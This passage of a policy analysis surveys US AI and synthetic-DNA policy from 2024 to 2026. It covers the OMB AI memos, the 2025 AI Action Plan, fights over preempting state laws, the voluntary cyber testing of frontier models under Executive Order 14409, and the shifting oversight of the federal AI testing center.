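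The US government published a new national policy on synthetic DNA on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes its terms. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from government-approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen sequences of 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) or more. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, the last in October 2027. Wang calls these the first such requirements, though OSTP had already made screening a condition of funding in 2024. The important change is that suppliers can no longer just vouch for themselves, which Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called real progress.

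The policy still has large gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that someone could evade it by splitting an order among several suppliers, and that it covers only researchers with federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it stops at the US border and does not apply to benchtop machines already in use. Foreign suppliers may adopt the rules anyway to keep American customers, an effect that *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) had predicted for US requirements in general. Privately funded buyers are harder to reach because OSTP can attach conditions only to federal money. For this reason, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend the rules. NIST must also carry out much of the work quickly, and Endy doubted that it would have the money.

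### What survived the change of president

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending the companies' reporting duty. His administration largely kept the safeguards on the government's own AI.

Biden's order had told OMB to set minimum practices for agencies, drawing on the Blueprint and NIST's framework. OMB did so in March 2024 with memo M-24-10. Agencies had to test AI that could affect people's rights or safety, assess its likely effects and monitor it in use. They had to stop using any such system that did not comply by December 1, 2024, unless it had a waiver or extension. Friedler and Selbst show that parts of the memo match the Blueprint almost word for word. Friedler worked on both and has an interest in their legacy, but anyone can check the matching passages. Agencies responded faster than they had to M-21-06. Of the 24 largest,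 19 published compliance plans by the deadline and the rest within weeks, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*.

The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which is about a third shorter. The new memo keeps the chief AI officers, the public inventories, the testing and the rule that agencies must stop using noncompliant systems. Agencies no longer have to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision or let them opt out, and the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear. Friedler and Selbst think the new memo deliberately weakens protection against discrimination, though they concede that some cuts may be simple editing. FedScoop found that agencies' next compliance plans changed only slightly.

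The guidance probably continued mainly because Congress had required OMB to issue it in laws from 2020 and 2022, independently of Biden's order. Some of the people were also the same. Lynne Parker, OSTP's second-in-command in 2025, had worked on AI there under both Trump and Biden. In December 2025, OMB added to the rules with M-26-04, a memo on buying language models that the Atlantic Council says sets new transparency requirements.

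| Document | Whom it bound | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | Federal agencies | Neither Biden nor Trump revoked it, and Congress wrote its inventories into law |
| *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) | Nobody | Some of its practices survive in M-25-21 |
| Voluntary commitments (2023) | Nobody by law | Congress never made them binding |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Federal agencies and developers of the largest models | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
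| DNA screening framework (2024) | Scientists with federal life-science funding | A stricter policy took its place in November 2026 |
| M-24-10, on using AI (2024) | Federal agencies | OMB replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025 and kept most of its structure |
| M-24-18, on buying AI (2024) | Federal agencies | OMB replaced it with M-25-22 on the same day |

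## Writing and carrying out the 2025 AI Action Plan

Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order gave three officials 180 days to write an action plan: the president's assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. Kratsios took part as the president's assistant rather than as OSTP director, but OSTP staff did much of the drafting.

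### How officials wrote the plan

OSTP asked for public comments on the plan in February 2025 and received 10,068. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Anthropic wanted the government to test models for national security risks, tighten controls on chip exports and add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. Many individuals objected to companies using artists' and writers' work without permission.

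The plan contains versions of several company requests, such as model testing, chip controls, faster construction of power supplies and pressure on state laws. The administration already favored most of these, so the overlap does not prove the companies shaped the policy. The individuals had less success. Copyright does not appear in the plan, and Trump sided with the developers on that issue in the speech that launched it.

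David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the special adviser and the plan's most visible advocate. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was OSTP's senior policy adviser for AI. Trump named Krishnan and Kratsios to their posts on the same day in December 2024, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Statement on Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan* (2024). Dean Ball, a policy researcher who joined OSTP in April 2025, was the main staff drafter. He left in August, a few weeks after the plan came out, so he was not involved in most of its implementation.

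### Three pillars and three orders

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, a day after the deadline. It contains more than 90 actions for federal agencies, grouped under three "pillars":

- Innovation. OSTP was to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, which it did that September. Regulators were to let companies try out AI under relaxed rules, and the Labor Department was to study AI's effects on jobs.
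- Infrastructure. Agencies were to speed up environmental permits for data centers and make federal land available for them.
- International diplomacy and security. The Commerce Department was to help companies sell complete packages of American AI to allies. It was also to enforce chip export controls more strictly, for example by exploring ways to verify where advanced chips are.

Trump signed three executive orders the same day. One speeds up permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and another created the export program. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. OMB wrote the detailed rules, memo M-26-04, in consultation with OSTP and others.

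Civil liberties groups objected that the government was using its buying power to influence what chatbots tell everyone, since a company is unlikely to build a separate model for federal customers. They also found the order's call for neutrality hard to reconcile with its condemnation of diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. Defenders replied that any customer may set terms for what it buys and that the order does not regulate private use. Vendors can comply partly by disclosing information, such as the instructions they give their models. This makes the rule easier to meet than its title suggests, but agencies still have to judge what counts as neutral.

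OSTP has a more direct role in education. In April 2025 Trump created a White House task force on AI education, chaired by OSTP's director. The task force organizes a national AI competition for students, but it depends on the Education and Labor departments and other agencies for money. The AI Action Plan built on this work with proposals for training workers.

### What the plan includes on safety

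The AI Action Plan rarely used the word "safety", but it addressed several problems that AI safety researchers work on. It acknowledged that the inner workings of the most capable models are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Its main concern was that the military cannot rely on a system whose behavior it cannot predict. It therefore recommended a research program at the Pentagon's DARPA on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Control research looks for ways to keep a model within limits even if it behaves badly, and robustness research aims to make a model work reliably under unusual conditions or attack. The plan also recommended including these subjects in the next national AI research plan.

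The AI Action Plan relied on the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to test models. The Biden administration had founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Lutnick also made it the industry's main government contact for AI testing (House Science Committee, 2026). CAISI would evaluate leading models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It would also check Chinese models for hidden vulnerabilities and for alignment with Communist Party positions. The plan gave it no power to demand access to a company's model or to stop a release. For biosecurity, the plan combined these evaluations with the screening of DNA orders.

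The AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models because they let small companies and researchers work without depending on a large developer, and because American models could become the standard abroad. It left developers to decide whether to release their models' weights. This conflicts somewhat with the plan's biosecurity measures, since a developer cannot withdraw weights once people have downloaded them, and users can often train away a model's safeguards. Testing before release would help, but only if the developer agreed to it and acted on the results.

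### Supporters and critics

Supporters liked the plan's practicality. Most actions name an agency to carry them out, so Congress and the public know whom to question later. Some people who worried about AI's dangers were also relieved, because they had feared that the administration would close the testing center. Anthropic praised the plan's support for infrastructure and testing, but said the government should also require developers to publish how they test their models.

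Dozens of labor, consumer and civil rights groups responded with a "People's AI Action Plan", arguing that the White House had put large technology companies ahead of workers and the public. The administration answered that growth would create jobs and that the plan already provided for retraining. Retraining may help people who lose their jobs, but it would not help someone wrongly denied a loan by an AI system.

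Critics concerned with national security accused the administration of undermining its own plan. About a week before publishing it, the administration had reversed course and decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there too. Sacks argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But computing power is scarce in China, and these chips help Chinese companies train models and compete with American companies. The plan aims to keep the United States ahead, and by that standard the critics have the better argument.

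### One recommendation in practice: state AI laws

Three weeks before the plan appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The AI Action Plan took a less direct approach. OMB would work with agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds for AI, and to limit the funds where those rules might make them less effective. States could still pass "prudent laws", a term the plan did not define. The approach was legally weak because agencies can add conditions to grants only as far as Congress has allowed.

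States kept passing AI laws, including a California law in September 2025 that requires developers of the most capable models to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Republican leaders tried and failed to use that year's defense bill to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law.

In December 2025, Trump then issued an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot override a state law, so he asked Sacks and Kratsios to recommend legislation. Their proposal was to leave some areas to the states, including child safety and states' own use of AI.

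Kratsios testified before a House Science subcommittee on January 14, 2026, and urged Congress to adopt a federal standard instead of a patchwork of state ones (McKenzie, 2026, *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*). But Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that he gave few details of what the administration would propose, and noted bipartisan support for state laws. Democrats attacked the campaign against state rules (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2026, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*).

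The White House published its legislative framework that March. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that unduly burden AI while letting states enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. It also proposed protections for children and opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. A company operating in 50 states has good reason to want one set of rules, but Congress would override state safeguards while putting fairly little in their place, at least for the most capable models.

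Congress had not passed such a law by October 2026, and some officials doubted the value of detailed legislation. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and helps lead the president's new AI task force, argued that rigid rules could become obsolete almost immediately (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). The midterm elections made broad preemption even less likely. The Democrat Zoe Lofgren is expected to lead the House Science Committee in the next Congress, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026).

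### Exports and global governance

The administration has more freedom to act abroad. Under the export order, groups of companies can propose a "full-stack" package of chips, data centers, models and applications, and ask for federal help in selling it. The Commerce Department runs the program in consultation with OSTP and the State Department. Kratsios said the United States had the best technology at every level and should "share it with the world", according to GovCIO's *White House Science Chief*. *OSTP Director Discusses American AI Export Stack, Safety Institute Rebranding* (Collins, 2025) reported that he also presented the package as a convenience for foreign governments, which could buy a working system without assembling one themselves. But buyers have reason to be cautious, because a country that depends on American technology is exposed to later changes in American policy.

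Kratsios has also promoted Technology Prosperity Deals, nonbinding agreements on research and technology that the United States reached with Britain, Japan and South Korea in the fall of 2025. The deal with Britain includes cooperation between the two countries' AI testing institutes. Either side can easily set such an agreement aside, as Washington did in December 2025 when it paused work on the British deal during a wider trade dispute.

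Kratsios prefers these deals to global rules. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He repeated the message at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The position still allows testing institutes to cooperate, since they can use the same tests without a common regulator.

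### How oversight of frontier models moved elsewhere

FedScoop reported that at the January hearing, Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources and said that government struggles to compete with private employers for testing experts. Representative Jay Obernolte, who questioned him, had sponsored a bill to put the center into law. In May, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. Fortune (2026) wrote that officials were considering policies much like the Biden-era ones they had criticized.

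By June, Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Influence had spread to a wider group, including Lutnick.

#### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals mainly with AI's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following steps:

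1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the design of a classified test of models' cyber abilities.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners".
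4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defenses early.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to selected partners, which may come well before the public can use the model. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing system. The order gives OSTP no role under its own name, but the lead agencies must consult the president's assistant for science and technology, currently Kratsios, about the framework, and the NSA must consult him when it designates models.

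The White House said on August 3 that the framework was final, but it released neither the document nor the testing measures (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret in September. Publishing cyber tests could help attackers or let developers train models to pass, which is a good reason to classify the tests but not to withhold basic facts such as which companies take part and what happens when a model does badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for strengthening the order so that the public does not have to take such systems on trust. Curi reports that officials had already used the voluntary reviews for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that the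 Commerce Department manages them.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar and the head of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists Kupor and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, among the members, but not Kratsios. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. These lists may be incomplete, but OSTP does not lead the group.

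The task force's members disagree about how much oversight AI needs. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while Michael is wary of anything that might slow development or protect the largest companies from competition. The task force's recommendations are due around mid-February 2027, 120 days after it adopted its charter on October 15.

On the same day it asked PCAST for a report on AI risk. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the council will examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The report does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. It is OSTP's clearest route into the task force's work, because Kratsios co-chairs the council. But several members have stakes in AI companies, so they will be advising on how far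 to hold their own businesses accountable.

#### Who directs the testing center

Kratsios has also gained some influence over CAISI, which was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) this fall. In about April, Lutnick invited him and Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, to help manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. In June, a senator wrote to both men about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In October, the administration planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

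By November, former officials were describing an informal arrangement in which CAISSI staff reported to "an office of the White House", which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) did not name. The October plan suggests that they reported to both OSTP and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cairncross has since left, and Clayton is acting national cyber director until the Senate confirms a successor (Sabin, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, 2026). If the October plan still holds, Kratsios now shares oversight of the center with Clayton, who leads AI policy overall.

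Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The center needs both, since it has no permanent director and ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research by the November report, so outsiders cannot easily check whether politics has affected its findings. Some work still reaches the public through partners. In October, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed through a CAISSI partnership, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

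### Progress on the plan's main actions

In the table, "begun" covers anything from a call for comments to a working program.

| Action | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which federal rules hold back AI | Done in September 2025 | OSTP's request for information |
| Set neutrality rules for buying language models | Done in December 2025 | Atlantic Council, on M-26-04 |
| Require federally funded researchers to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders | Done in November 2026, taking effect in stages | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
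| Test frontier models for national security risks | Begun, but the center has stopped publishing its research | ABC News |
| Export full packages of American AI | Begun | House Science Committee |
| Speed up permits for data centers | Begun | Executive order of July 2025 |
| Take state AI laws into account in federal funding | Begun | Executive order of December 2025 |
| Publish a new national AI research plan | Begun; OSTP collected comments in 2025 | NITRD |
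| Expand shared computing for researchers | Begun, but now mainly for the Genesis Mission | UIDP |
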